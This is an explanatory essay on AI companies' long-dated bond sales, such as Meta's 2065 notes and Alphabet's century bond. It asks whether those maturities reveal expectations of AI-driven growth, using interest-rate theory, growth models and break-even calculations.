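# What the debt maturities of AI companies reveal about their expectations of AI-driven growth

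## Bonds, interest rates and the inference from borrowing to belief

Large technology companies now borrow to fund part of their spending on artificial intelligence (AI), and some of their bonds fall due 40, 50 or even 100 years after the sale. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that very fast AI-driven growth would push interest rates far above today's level. If they are right, a company that expects such growth has a reason to borrow early and fix its rate for decades, so outsiders might be able to infer something about its expectations from the repayment dates it picks. This evidence is appealing partly because, unlike a chief executive's remarks about AI, borrowing puts the company's money at stake.

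On 30 October 2025 Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, sold $30 billion of bonds in six parts, or tranches. According to Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), the earliest tranche falls due in 2030 and the last, $4.5 billion at 5.75% a year, in 2065. The day before the sale, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in a few years and others in five, seven or more. He wanted to build capacity early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases", according to the call transcript that Meta (2025) published. Meta therefore took on 40-year debt while preparing for superintelligence that might arrive within a few years, which raises the question of what such long borrowing implies about the company's expectations.

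### How a bond works

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower sells each piece for roughly its face value, pays interest on it every year (the coupon) and returns the face value on a set date (the maturity). A $1,000 piece of Meta's longest tranche pays $57.50 a year until 2065, when Meta also returns the $1,000. On the whole $4.5 billion tranche, Meta pays about $259 million in interest a year, or a little over $10 billion by maturity.

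A bond's coupon is fixed when the bond is sold, but its price changes afterwards. The yield is the yearly return that a buyer earns at the current price by holding the bond to maturity. Someone who pays $900 for $1,000 of Meta's 2065 notes still collects $57.50 a year and $1,000 at maturity, so the yield is about 6.45%. Prices and yields always move in opposite directions, and the prices of long bonds move most. Duration measures this sensitivity. As Chow and colleagues explain, when rates rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration. Calculated from their coupons, the duration of Meta's five-year notes is about 4.4 and that of its 40-year notes about 15.5. A one-point rise would cost holders around 4% of the value of the five-year notes and around 14% of the value of the 40-year notes (a bit less than 15.5% because the rule is approximate).

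Meta's coupon is a fixed rate. A floating rate follows a market rate, so if the rate on a $1,000 loan rises from 5% to 7%, the yearly payment rises from $50 to $70. Borrowers can turn floating payments into fixed ones with an interest-rate swap, a contract to exchange one for the other. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports that technology companies do this partly because private lenders tend to prefer floating-rate loans. It quotes an estimate that the effect of these swaps in a single quarter was equivalent to about $50 billion of ten-year bonds. A list of a company's bonds can therefore understate how much of its debt carries a fixed rate.

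These rates are all nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for inflation. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. If lenders expected 2.5% inflation, for example, a 5.75% nominal rate would be about 3.25% real. The argument about AI concerns real rates, but Meta's coupon is a fixed nominal rate, which would appeal just as much to a borrower who feared inflation and never thought about AI.

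Yields plotted against maturity form the yield curve, which usually slopes upward. Meta's coupons ran from 4.2% for five years to 5.75% for 40 years. For Treasuries, the bonds of the US government, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (2026) gave yields of 4.5% at ten years and 4.90% at 30 in June 2026. Some of the slope may come from an expectation that short-term rates will rise. The rest is mostly the term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. If investors expect short rates to average 4.2% over 30 years (again illustrative) and the 30-year Treasury yields 4.9%, the term premium is 0.7 points. Nobody observes the expectation and the premium separately, which makes it hard to infer a forecast from a long-term rate.

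Meta also pays more than the government because it is more likely to default. The difference in yield at the same maturity is called the credit spread. The DESK's market report *Origination* gives a spread of 0.78 percentage points for Meta's ten-year notes. Their coupon was 4.875%, so the ten-year Treasury yield was about 4.1% when the notes were priced.

### Why companies full of cash began to borrow

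Meta is one of the hyperscalers, the small group of companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Fortune (2025) lists the top five publicly traded hyperscalers as Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For a decade they funded most of their capital spending on buildings and machines from their own earnings. The AI build-out has been reducing their free cash flow, which is the money left after that spending.

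Meta's finances were strong in the quarter before its October bond sale. Revenue rose 26% on the year to $51.2 billion, though costs rose 32% (Meta, 2025). VectorShift's summary of the quarter puts capital spending at $19.4 billion and free cash flow at $10.6 billion, with $44.4 billion in cash and securities against $28.8 billion of debt. But Meta expected to spend as much as $72 billion over 2025 and to increase spending even faster the next year, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The October sale roughly doubled its debt in a day. The columnist Mike Dolan took the sale as a sign that large cash reserves no longer covered all of the spending.

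Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $30 Billion of Bonds as AI Frenzy Fuels Record Orders* (2025) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers will spend about $3 trillion on infrastructure by the end of 2028. The companies' cash flows would cover roughly half of that, and the other $1.5 trillion or so would have to come from outside sources.

Fortune reported in December 2025 that Bank of America analysts thought the five companies could cover their near-term capital spending from cash and were borrowing for flexibility and a better cost of capital. That view was harder to defend by the following summer. Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, which Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) attributes largely to AI spending. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* puts AI capital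 spending for 2026 above $750 billion, more than free cash flow could cover.

Bonds filled part of the gap. The five companies sold $40 billion of bonds in 2020 and $121 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman Sachs (2026) puts the 2025 total at $108 billion and reports $194 billion for only part of 2026.

### The inference in four premises

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by raising yearly growth several-fold. A timeline belief is the set of probabilities that a person or company assigns to the possible arrival dates of transformative AI, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045 (made-up numbers). Inferring Meta's timeline belief from its notes due in 2065 requires four premises.

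1. Transformative AI would raise interest rates.
2. A company that expects this before the market does gains by fixing its rate for a long time.
3. AI companies have borrowed this way, and more so than before.
4. No other motive explains the borrowing as well.

The discussion began with the first premise. Chow and colleagues reasoned that people have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, or to be dead, so either prospect makes lenders scarce and real rates high. They then used real rates to infer what investors expected. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so they concluded that either investors thought transformative AI unlikely for decades, or the market was wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used low rates to argue against the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people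 at every task. It relied on a one-year real rate of 1.2%, which is an odd choice for a 20-year question. Its 30-year figure, also 1.6%, is stronger evidence.

The economist Tyler Cowen also expected higher real rates, but for a different reason. In his column *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates* (2024), he predicted that an AI boom would create enormous demand for capital, and that borrowers competing for it would bid rates up. Some evidence now supports this. Fund managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) blame corporate bond sales for part of the rise in long-term Treasury yields, and BNN Bloomberg notes that real yields rose in 2026 while inflation expectations did not. But heavy borrowing can raise rates without explosive growth, even if the data centers disappoint. A treasurer who expected only the rush for capital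 would therefore also want to lock in fixed rates early.

The second premise also comes from the 2023 post, in which Chow and colleagues advised readers who thought the market was wrong to bet on rising rates or borrow while they could lock in rates that were "too low". They had investors and philanthropists in mind, but the advice extends easily to a corporate treasurer. If new long-term bonds paid 9% in 2032, to take an illustrative figure, Meta would still pay $57.50 a year on each $1,000 borrowed, while a new borrower would pay $90. The words "before the market does" matter because lenders who shared the company's expectation would already have charged a higher rate, and the company would gain nothing on average by borrowing long. The bond could therefore reveal a disagreement between Meta and its lenders, but not optimism about AI that they share.

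The totals above appear to support the third premise, as does Alphabet's sale of a 100-year bond in February 2026, the first by a technology company since IBM's in the 1990s, but Meta's record is mixed. Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2023) lists $1.75 billion of 40-year notes, at the same 5.75%, in a sale of $8.5 billion. Meta's *Prospectus Supplement* for its August 2024 sale lists $2.75 billion of 40-year notes out of $10.5 billion. The 40-year share thus rose from 21% to 26%, then fell to 15% in October 2025, when Meta borrowed much more but did not tilt the sale towards its longest maturity.

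Most of the problems are in the fourth premise. Zuckerberg's remarks about superintelligence explain why Meta wanted $30 billion, but not why some of the debt matures in 2065. A company may want to match long-lived assets with long-term fixed rates, a motive BNN Bloomberg mentions, or it may simply sell what lenders are keen to buy. According to Advisor Perspectives, lenders were keen that October partly because they wanted to lock in yields before they fell further. The history of very long bonds does not settle the motive either. Semafor's *Alphabet tees up rare 100-year bond* (2026) observes that such bonds were more common when rates were low and borrowers could lock them in. Yet The Daily Economy's *Why Do Investors Keep Buying Century Bonds?* recounts that some companies sold them in the 1990s and locked in high rates, so the long maturity was no sign of foresight about interest rates.

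The economics blog Marginal Revolution, which Cowen co-writes, posted the news of Alphabet's bond under the title *This security will be pricing something (but what?)* (2026) but did not answer the question.

### The opposite reading

Other writers interpreted the same bonds as a bet that the world won't change much. Lending to Meta for 40 years at 5.75% assumes that dollars, courts and Meta will still exist in 2065, and that 5.75% will still be a reasonable interest rate. ThePrint's *Alphabet issues a 100-year bond* treats the century bond as proof that a private company has convinced the market it will be viable until 2126. Gizmodo described pension funds as betting that Google will still be making a lot of money in a hundred years, and ARPU, a technology newsletter, said debt markets were treating AI as a stable business, much like a utility. GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond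 tells us about the credit cycle* says the buyers "clearly do not believe interest rates will rise any time soon".

These claims about lenders are plausible, but they apply poorly to the borrower, because the two sides face opposite risks. Chow and colleagues give the extreme case of someone who thinks there is an even chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If that person borrows $10 at no interest, the expected repayment is only $5. Similarly, if a company thinks money may mean something quite different in 2065, a distant repayment date gives it no reason to borrow less, and may give it a reason to borrow more.

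A company with ordinary expectations could also have sold Meta's 2065 notes, to pay for buildings it means to use for decades. So could a company whose managers privately expected the boom to end badly and wanted to raise the money first. A Slashdot commenter interpreted Alphabet's bond this way, as a sign that insiders see a bubble. It is only a comment, but the logic is sound enough. A believer in transformative AI and a pessimist about the boom could therefore both have good reason to choose the same maturity.

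## Whether transformative AI would raise interest rates

The first premise is that transformative AI would raise interest rates. The case for it starts from a textbook formula, which gives a real interest rate of 31% when the economy grows by 30% a year. In more detailed models, long-term rates rise much less, and in one they fall.

### The Ramsey rule

Someone who expects the same income next year as this year might lend $1,000 at a low rate, just enough to make up for the wait. If she expects her income to double, that rate won't persuade her, because an extra dollar will mean less to her once she is richer. She would rather spend the $1,000 now, or even borrow to spend more. When most people are in her position, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so interest rates rise.

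The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts this into symbols. Let r be the real interest rate and g the yearly growth of her consumption. Her impatience is ρ (rho), meaning that she values satisfaction a year from now ρ percent less than satisfaction today. The last symbol, θ (theta), measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal: when her consumption rises by 1%, the value to her of one more dollar falls by about θ percent. Growth therefore makes next year's dollar worth θg percent less to her, and impatience takes off another ρ percent. She lends only if the interest makes up for both:

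r = ρ + θg

This is an approximation. The exact version is 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ, and the difference matters only when growth is very fast. With ρ at 1%, the simple rule gives these real interest rates:

| Yearly growth | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) also use 31% as their benchmark in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic paper that grew out of their forum post. They define the good version of transformative AI as technology that pushes world growth above 30% a year. Economists disagree about θ. The paper cites a range for 1/θ that implies values of θ from 0.5 to 5, and one estimate from mortgage data implies 10. With θ = 10, 30% growth would mean an interest rate of 301%. That figure is not a literal forecast, but even θ = 0.5 gives 16%.

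### Adding the risk of extinction

A high real interest rate could reflect expected extinction risk as well as expected growth, because a lender gets nothing from a repayment if she is dead. If there is a 1% chance each year that humanity dies out, she needs roughly one more percentage point of interest, as if she had become more impatient. Economists therefore add the yearly extinction risk to ρ. With ρ at 1%, growth at 2%, θ = 1 and an extinction risk of 5% a year, the real rate is about 8% instead of 3%.

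However, fear of an AI catastrophe would raise interest rates noticeably only if people thought the risk was high. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Spread evenly over 30 years, that comes to 0.35% a year, which would add about a third of a percentage point to interest rates.

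There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and also after researchers corrected their underestimates of how long they would live. There is less evidence on shared dangers. Chow and colleagues report that in the 1980s saving tended to be lower in rich countries where people feared nuclear war more, but they describe the American survey evidence as showing the opposite. People may save more for a war they expect to survive, because savings would be useful afterwards, so the argument about interest rates applies only to a catastrophe that leaves no one alive to use their savings.

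### Why a chance of explosive growth moves long rates less

Interest rates would reach 31% only if people were sure that 30% growth was about to start. The yield on a 30-year bond sold today also reflects the years before any acceleration and the possibility that growth never accelerates.

As an illustration, suppose that θ = 1, ρ = 1%, and growth stays at 2% for ten years, then has an even chance of jumping to 30% or remaining at 2%. Expected consumption after 30 years would be about 117 times today's, equivalent to growth of 17% a year. Putting 17% into the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 18%, but the correct 30-year rate is 5.4%. With no chance of a jump, it would be 3%.

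A lender values a bond by how much a dollar will be worth to her in each possible future. If growth jumps, she will be about 230 times richer and the repayment will be worth very little to her, but if it doesn't, the repayment will keep its full value. An even chance of a jump therefore cuts the bond's value to her by about half, which is equivalent to about 2.4 percentage points a year over 30 years. An even chance of extinction would have the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, treat the two extremes alike because a bond's repayment is worthless both to people who are dead and to people who already have everything they want.

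In the same example, a 10% chance of the jump raises the 30-year rate by only 0.4 percentage points, to 3.4%. A 90% chance raises it to 11%, and certainty raises it to 21%. The disputed value of θ makes little difference at a 50% chance, where the rate rises by 2.1 points if θ is 0.5 and by 2.5 points if θ is 2. Beliefs about timelines matter far more, and long-term rates respond strongly only when people are nearly certain of the jump.

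### What the data show about growth and rates

Expected inflation is hard to measure, so Chow and colleagues took real rates from bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, using yields from the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, and twelve other countries. For a larger set of countries, they also took the yields on ordinary ten-year government bonds and subtracted professional inflation forecasts collected by the survey firm Consensus Economics, whose data cover 89 countries. Expected growth came from the same surveys, as ten-year forecasts of consumption and GDP. Finally, they subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk from its real rates.

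They then estimated how much a country's ten-year real rate rose when forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point. The estimates averaged 0.53 points and ranged from about 0.2 to 1. The link was positive whether they compared consecutive surveys or surveys two or five years apart. In Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, higher real rates also tended to precede faster actual growth over the following 10 to 20 years. This last result is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

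The average slope estimates θ and is about half the benchmark value of 1. Taken at face value, it implies that a lasting rise in growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4 points to real rates, and a rise to 30% would add about 15. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which a growth forecast moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, so the slope comes mostly from small changes in outlook. Changes in expected growth also explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues respond that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh all other influences on rates, which is reasonable, but the sample contains no comparable event.

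However, Andrews and Farboodi list five studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues offer a fairly good explanation. Several earlier studies used short-term rates, which central banks raise to slow the economy, so high rates and low growth appear together for a while even if growth drives rates in the long run. Some also estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be very inaccurate. In September 2023, that method would have given 3.7% for the United States, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

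This explanation supports the use of long-term rates and forecasts, but a correlation between the two doesn't prove that growth causes rates to rise. The 2023 draft described a planned test using news about patents but had no results yet. By December 2024, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2024) stated in its abstract that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates.

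They based their conclusion about markets on how low rates were. In a footnote that they warn against taking seriously, they applied their estimates to the ten-year American real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 and got growth of 2.6% a year for the next decade. For Britain, where the real rate was slightly negative, they got 0.7%. Both figures are far below explosive growth, so they proposed using real rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

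Real rates have risen since then. Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) reports that professional forecasters and a Federal Reserve model now point to persistently higher real rates across advanced economies. If the theory is right, real rates are still far too low for investors to be confident of explosive growth. But a 10% chance of it would add only 0.4 points to long-term yields, which could easily go unnoticed among everything else that moves them.

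### Saving for a share of AI labor

People might also save because wealth could determine who benefits from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this. In the model, transformative AI takes over all human labor the day it arrives, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. Workers' former wages go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it.

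The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much more AI labor richer households get. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share and only growth matters, so the model is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model with extinction left out. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another when AI arrives gets 10% more AI labor. Higher values favor the rich even more.

Maresca took the timeline beliefs from two sources. One is the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has published well-known forecasts of AI's arrival, and the other is the forecasting platform Metaculus, which gives more weight to the next few years. The model then produces these interest rates for the first year in which people hold such beliefs:

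| λ | One-year rate (Cotra) | 30-year rate (Cotra) | One-year rate (Metaculus) | 30-year rate (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without any of these beliefs, the rate would be about 2.8%. Growth alone barely changes the one-year rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year, but it adds about 3 to 4.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate. Competition for AI labor adds several more. If AI still hasn't arrived, the one-year rate rises sharply for about five years and then declines under the Metaculus timeline, while under Cotra's it rises gradually and then declines modestly. Once AI arrives, rates quickly settle at about 35% according to Maresca, though his formula and parameters seem to give 31%, the same as the Ramsey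 rule.

A rush to save would raise interest rates in this case, even though more saving normally lowers them, because households can get a larger share of AI labor only by owning capital, such as machines and buildings. Bonds do not increase their share, so anyone who lends money gives up the chance to own more capital when AI arrives, and wants a high rate in return. If the rate were lower, everyone would borrow to buy capital. Meta is doing something like this when it sells bonds to build data centers. All the households end up with the same share anyway, so competing for a larger one leaves them worse off.

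This result depends heavily on treating bonds and capital differently. If a million dollars in bonds secured as much AI labor as a million dollars in data centers, lenders would have no reason to demand the extra interest, and the bond rate would follow the return on capital, which falls in the model as households accumulate capital. The households also save around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The rows of the table with λ above 0 are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect on interest rates than of its size, and even the direction depends on who can turn which kinds of wealth into control over AI.

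### If the people who buy bonds don't get richer

A year later Maresca reached the opposite result. According to the abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his newer model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Yields fall a little at every maturity. The equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%.

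The change comes from dropping the assumption that all households are alike. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI can shift wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may own few of those assets and depend on wages that AI reduces. The Ramsey rule still applies to them, but g is the growth of their own consumption. If they expect their consumption to shrink by 2% a year, then with θ = 1 and ρ = 1% they will accept a real rate of −1%, however fast the economy is growing.

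Fear of a loss can lower interest rates just as an expected loss can. In another made-up example, suppose a worker's consumption will grow by 2% next year, except that there is a 5% chance that automation cuts it in half. With θ = 1, she would accept a real rate of about −1.9%, compared with 3% without the risk. With θ = 2, the rate drops from about 5% to −8.6%. Even a small chance of a large loss can outweigh the effect of a lot of expected growth. Economists call saving in response to such a risk precautionary saving.

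Chow and colleagues also considered unequal risks, citing a result by the economist Iván Werning in which people save against personal misfortunes, such as losing a job. This saving lowers the interest rate, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by as much as it would without those risks. The result assumes that the misfortunes don't become more common or severe when growth speeds up. AI might both raise growth and destroy jobs, in which case the assumption fails. A better reply to the concern about unequal risks may be that workers with few savings can't buy many bonds, even if they fear losing their jobs. The direction of rates then depends on whether the wealthy, who do most of the saving, expect to gain.

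If they do gain, they might save the money. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero in which an AI boom enriches households that save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. The extra savings push interest rates down, even though consumption may rise broadly.

Cowen, however, expects demand for capital to push rates up. He thinks AGI could plausibly raise investment by 5% or more of American GDP, while aging populations spend their savings. In a 2026 Reuters column, Mike Dolan cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI capital spending over five years. The hyperscalers are clearly already building, although in theory companies facing uncertain and irreversible investments might wait, which would keep rates down.

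Both forces could be at work at different times. The investment firm PIMCO argues that precautionary saving and better government finances might lower neutral rates over the next several years, even if AI raises growth in the long run. The neutral rate is the real short-term rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Andrews and Farboodi, who found that Treasury yields fell around major AI model releases, mention a theory that AI growth would bring in tax revenue and make government debt safer. That could lower Treasury yields without making people more willing to lend to companies, so Meta's borrowing costs might not fall.

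### If richer people still want more

The Ramsey rule depends on people valuing extra money less as they get richer. They might not if they care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because growth that lifts everybody equally would leave them wanting extra money as much as before. Chow and colleagues accept that growth wouldn't affect the real rate at all under this extreme assumption. Growth would still affect the rate if people cared even partly about their own standard of living.

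New products raise a similar problem. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) contains the objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can mean more of the goods people already own, which soon become less exciting, or things that no amount of money could buy before. Chow and colleagues cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high forever. For example, someone who expects a treatment for aging to go on sale in 2040 would have a strong reason to save for it now.

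The objection is especially hard to dismiss for AI, since its enthusiasts expect it to invent new goods. But past growth also brought many new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones, and the estimates from recent decades still show rates rising with expected growth. The average slope of 0.53 may already include some of this effect, which is a reason to prefer it to the benchmark of 1. Fear of extinction would raise rates regardless of new goods, because people have less reason to save for goods they may not live to buy.

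### Central banks and falling prices

Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down inflation and give the central bank room to cut its policy rate, as Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im (2026) report in *From AI productivity to disinflation*, an article for the financial company State Street. They describe opinion as divided and ask in the subtitle whether the argument is a non sequitur.

There is good reason to doubt that a central bank could keep long-term real interest rates low if AI sped up growth. A central bank controls short-term nominal rates. If it holds them down while people want to borrow against higher future incomes and companies want to build, spending exceeds what the economy can produce and prices rise. The bank then has to raise rates or tolerate the inflation. Chow and colleagues make a similar distinction between the short run, when prices and wages adjust slowly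 and policy affects real rates, and the long run, when growth does. Lenzu, an economist at New York University, argues that AI makes it harder to tell a temporary boom from a lasting change in the economy. Central banks' mistakes could therefore last for some time, but a bank would have to keep making the same mistake for decades to hold down the real cost of 40-year borrowing.

Falling prices are a bigger complication in interpreting the borrowing. If AI makes goods so cheap that prices fall by 2% a year, a real rate of 6% corresponds to a nominal rate of only about 4%, below the 30-year Treasury yield in June 2026. The real cost of Meta's 5.75% notes would then be about 7.9%, and Meta would have done better to wait and borrow at the lower nominal rates. A company could therefore be right about both AI and real rates and still lose by locking in a nominal rate.

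How likely deflation is to offset a rise in real interest rates, and so keep nominal rates from rising, depends on the central bank. The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, and if it reaches that target, nominal rates rise along with real ones. Deflation also can't fully offset a very large increase. Nominal rates can't fall far below zero, because people would hold cash instead, so with a real rate of 31%, prices would have to fall by about 24% a year to keep the nominal rate at zero. A rise of two or three points would be much easier to offset.

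If investors expected deflation, the quoted yields on inflation-linked Treasury bonds would understate true real rates. The government repays at least the original face value when these bonds mature, even if prices have fallen, and investors would accept a lower yield in return for this guarantee.

### How large a rise the models support

The numbers from the Ramsey rule describe an economy in which very fast growth is certain. They may be a fair guide to short-term rates after transformative AI has arrived, when real rates of 15% to 30% or more are possible if most savers share in the growth, but they are a poor guide to the yield on a 30-year bond while the arrival is still uncertain.

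For that bond, the growth-only version of Maresca's 2025 model gives a rise of about 3 to 4.5 points if savers in general come to share the timelines of Cotra or Metaculus. The simpler example with an even chance of explosive growth gives a rise of 2.4 points. Competition for AI labor could push the rise to between 9 and 13 points, but only if bonds are useless in that competition and people save at unprecedented rates. Maresca's 2026 model instead gives a small fall.

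If people come to take transformative AI seriously, a reasonable working estimate is therefore that long-term real interest rates would rise by 2 to 4.5 percentage points. There is a real possibility that they wouldn't rise, because bond buyers might miss out on the gains from AI. If rates did rise by that much, and inflation expectations and credit spreads stayed the same, a company that could borrow for 40 years at 5.75% in 2025 would have to pay roughly 8% to 10%.

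## What a borrower gains by fixing its rate for decades

The second premise is that a company gains by fixing its rate for decades if it expects higher rates before the market does. But a long bond usually costs more than a short one from the first year, so a company that correctly expects rates to rise can still lose money if they rise too late or too little.

### The gain on one bond

Suppose a company sells a 30-year bond at 5.5%, and five years later the market rate for such debt has risen to 10% (the round figures here and below are illustrative). For each $100 it borrowed, the company still pays $5.50 a year for 25 more years and then repays the $100, while a new borrower would pay $10 a year.

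Investors price the old bond by discounting its remaining payments at the new rate:

P = C × [1 − (1 + y)^−n] / y + F / (1 + y)^n

P is the price, C the yearly coupon, F the face value, y the market rate and n the number of years left. With C = 5.5, F = 100, y = 10% and n = 25, the steps are:

1. At 10% a year, $1 grows to $10.83 in 25 years, so the final $100 is worth 100 / 10.83 = $9.23 today.
2. By the same reasoning, $1 a year for 25 years is worth $9.077 today, so the coupons are worth 5.5 × 9.077 = $49.92.
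3. The bond is therefore worth $59.15, or about 59 cents on the dollar.

The lender has lost about 41 cents on the dollar, and the borrower has gained the same amount. The borrower's gain comes from lower interest payments rather than a cash payout. For every $100 borrowed, it saves $4.50 a year compared with borrowing at 10%, and those savings are worth 4.5 × 9.077 = $40.85 today. The gain applies only to money it has already borrowed, so it would pay 10% on any new borrowing for data centers.

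Alphabet has already made a similar gain. In August 2020, it sold $2 billion of 40-year notes at 2.25% (Alphabet, 2020). Six years later, it had to offer 6.375% on 30-year notes and 6.5% on 40-year notes. At a yield of 6.4%, the 2020 notes would be worth about 43 cents on the dollar, a gain of more than $1.1 billion for Alphabet. Low rates in 2020 were reason enough to sell those notes, regardless of what Alphabet believed about AI.

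### Compared with five-year debt

The company could instead have borrowed for five years at 4.5% and then fixed a rate for the remaining 25. It would have saved $1 a year on each $100 borrowed during those five years. If it used the savings to pay down other debt costing 4.5%, they would be worth $5.47 by the end of year five.

In the simplest case, the 25-year rate at that point is either 10%, with probability p, or still 5.5%. If rates haven't moved, the long bond has cost the company $5.47 for nothing. If they have jumped, the long bond has gained it $40.85 for the same $5.47. A risk-neutral borrower, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, is indifferent when

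p × 40.85 = 5.47, so p = 13.4%.

A company should therefore sell the 30-year bond if it puts the chance of the jump above about 13%, and borrow for five years if it puts the chance lower.

The break-even depends heavily on when rates jump and by how much. In the table below, the company borrows short-term at 4.5% until the date in the first column, then fixes its rate for the rest of the 30 years. The fixed rate is 5.5% if rates haven't jumped.

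| Date of the possible jump | Jump to 8% | Jump to 10% | Jump to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| After 5 years | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| After 10 years | 50% | 32% | 21% |
| After 15 years | 97% | 61% | 37% |
| After 20 years | never worth it | never worth it | 66% |

The long bond is less worthwhile if the jump comes late, because the company has paid the extra interest for longer and has fewer years left to benefit from the low rate. If rates jump to 10% after 20 years, the long bond is a losing choice even if the company was certain of the jump. The size of the jump matters less beyond a certain point, because the gain can't exceed the $100 face value however high rates go. With a jump after five years, the break-even probability therefore never falls below about 5.5%.

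The benefit of fixing a rate depends on when borrowing costs rise, which may be well before transformative AI arrives. If lenders became convinced in 2030 that it would arrive in 2040, long rates could rise in 2030. A company therefore needs to estimate when lenders will change their minds as well as when the technology will arrive. If it expects both in the late 2040s, the expected rise in rates gives it no reason to sell a 30-year bond now.

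The calculation also assumes that the company fixes its rate after five years whatever happens. If it instead keeps renewing five-year debt at 4.5% for as long as rates stay the same, the long bond costs an extra dollar a year for the full 30 years, and the break-even rises to about 36%. That figure is somewhat too high for a real company, because it ignores the chance that rates jump after year five.

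The actual gap between short and long rates was wider than one point when Meta borrowed in October 2025. Meta paid 4.2% on its five-year notes and 5.625% on its 30-year notes. At those rates, borrowing for 30 years breaks even if the probability of a jump after five years is about 20% for a jump in long rates to 10%, or about 31% for a jump to 8%. On the $6.5 billion of 30-year notes, a jump to 10% would be worth about $2.6 billion to Meta, which would have paid about $0.5 billion in extra interest by then. Both sums are small compared with Meta's revenue in a single quarter.

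### Beating the forward rate

Lenders already charge something for the possibility that rates will rise. A forward rate is the future interest rate implied by today's yields on bonds of different maturities. In the example, the five-year rate of 4.5% and the 30-year rate of 5.5% imply a forward rate of about 5.9% on a 25-year loan starting in five years. At that rate, the old bond would be worth $94.53, and the borrower's gain of $5.47 would cancel the extra interest.

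If the 25-year rate after five years were 5.7%, rates would have risen, as the company expected, but the company would have gained only $2.63 from the old bond and would have been better off with five-year debt. A borrower profits from fixing early only if rates end up above the forward rate.

The break-even probability is 13.4% because a bond with that chance of being worth $59.15, and otherwise worth $100, is worth $94.53 on average. If lenders demanded no term premium, the price would be consistent with their believing in a 13.4% chance of the jump, and a company with the same belief would expect to gain nothing. If the whole slope of the yield curve were term premium, lenders might expect no jump, but the company would still need to put the chance at 13.4% to break even. Interpreting the technology companies' bonds therefore requires knowing what real forward rates were when the companies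 borrowed.

*The Life Cycle of Make-whole Call Provisions* (Brown and Powers, 2012) describes an older literature in which managers chose bond terms to speculate on interest rates, believing they understood rates better than investors did. This explanation largely fell out of favor as economists came to believe that markets are reasonably efficient, which is also a reason to doubt that companies can beat forward rates. AI companies might be an exception, since they see their own models and research before anyone else does. But they could know that a model works well without knowing how millions of savers will respond.

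### How much a longer maturity adds

If every maturity carried the same 5.5% coupon, the jump in interest rates to 10% after five years would gain the borrower 17 cents on the dollar on a 10-year bond, 34 cents on a 20-year bond and 41 cents on a 30-year bond. The gain would be 43 cents on a 40-year bond and 45 cents on a 100-year bond. At a 10% rate, payments more than 30 years away are worth very little, so reducing them adds little to the gain.

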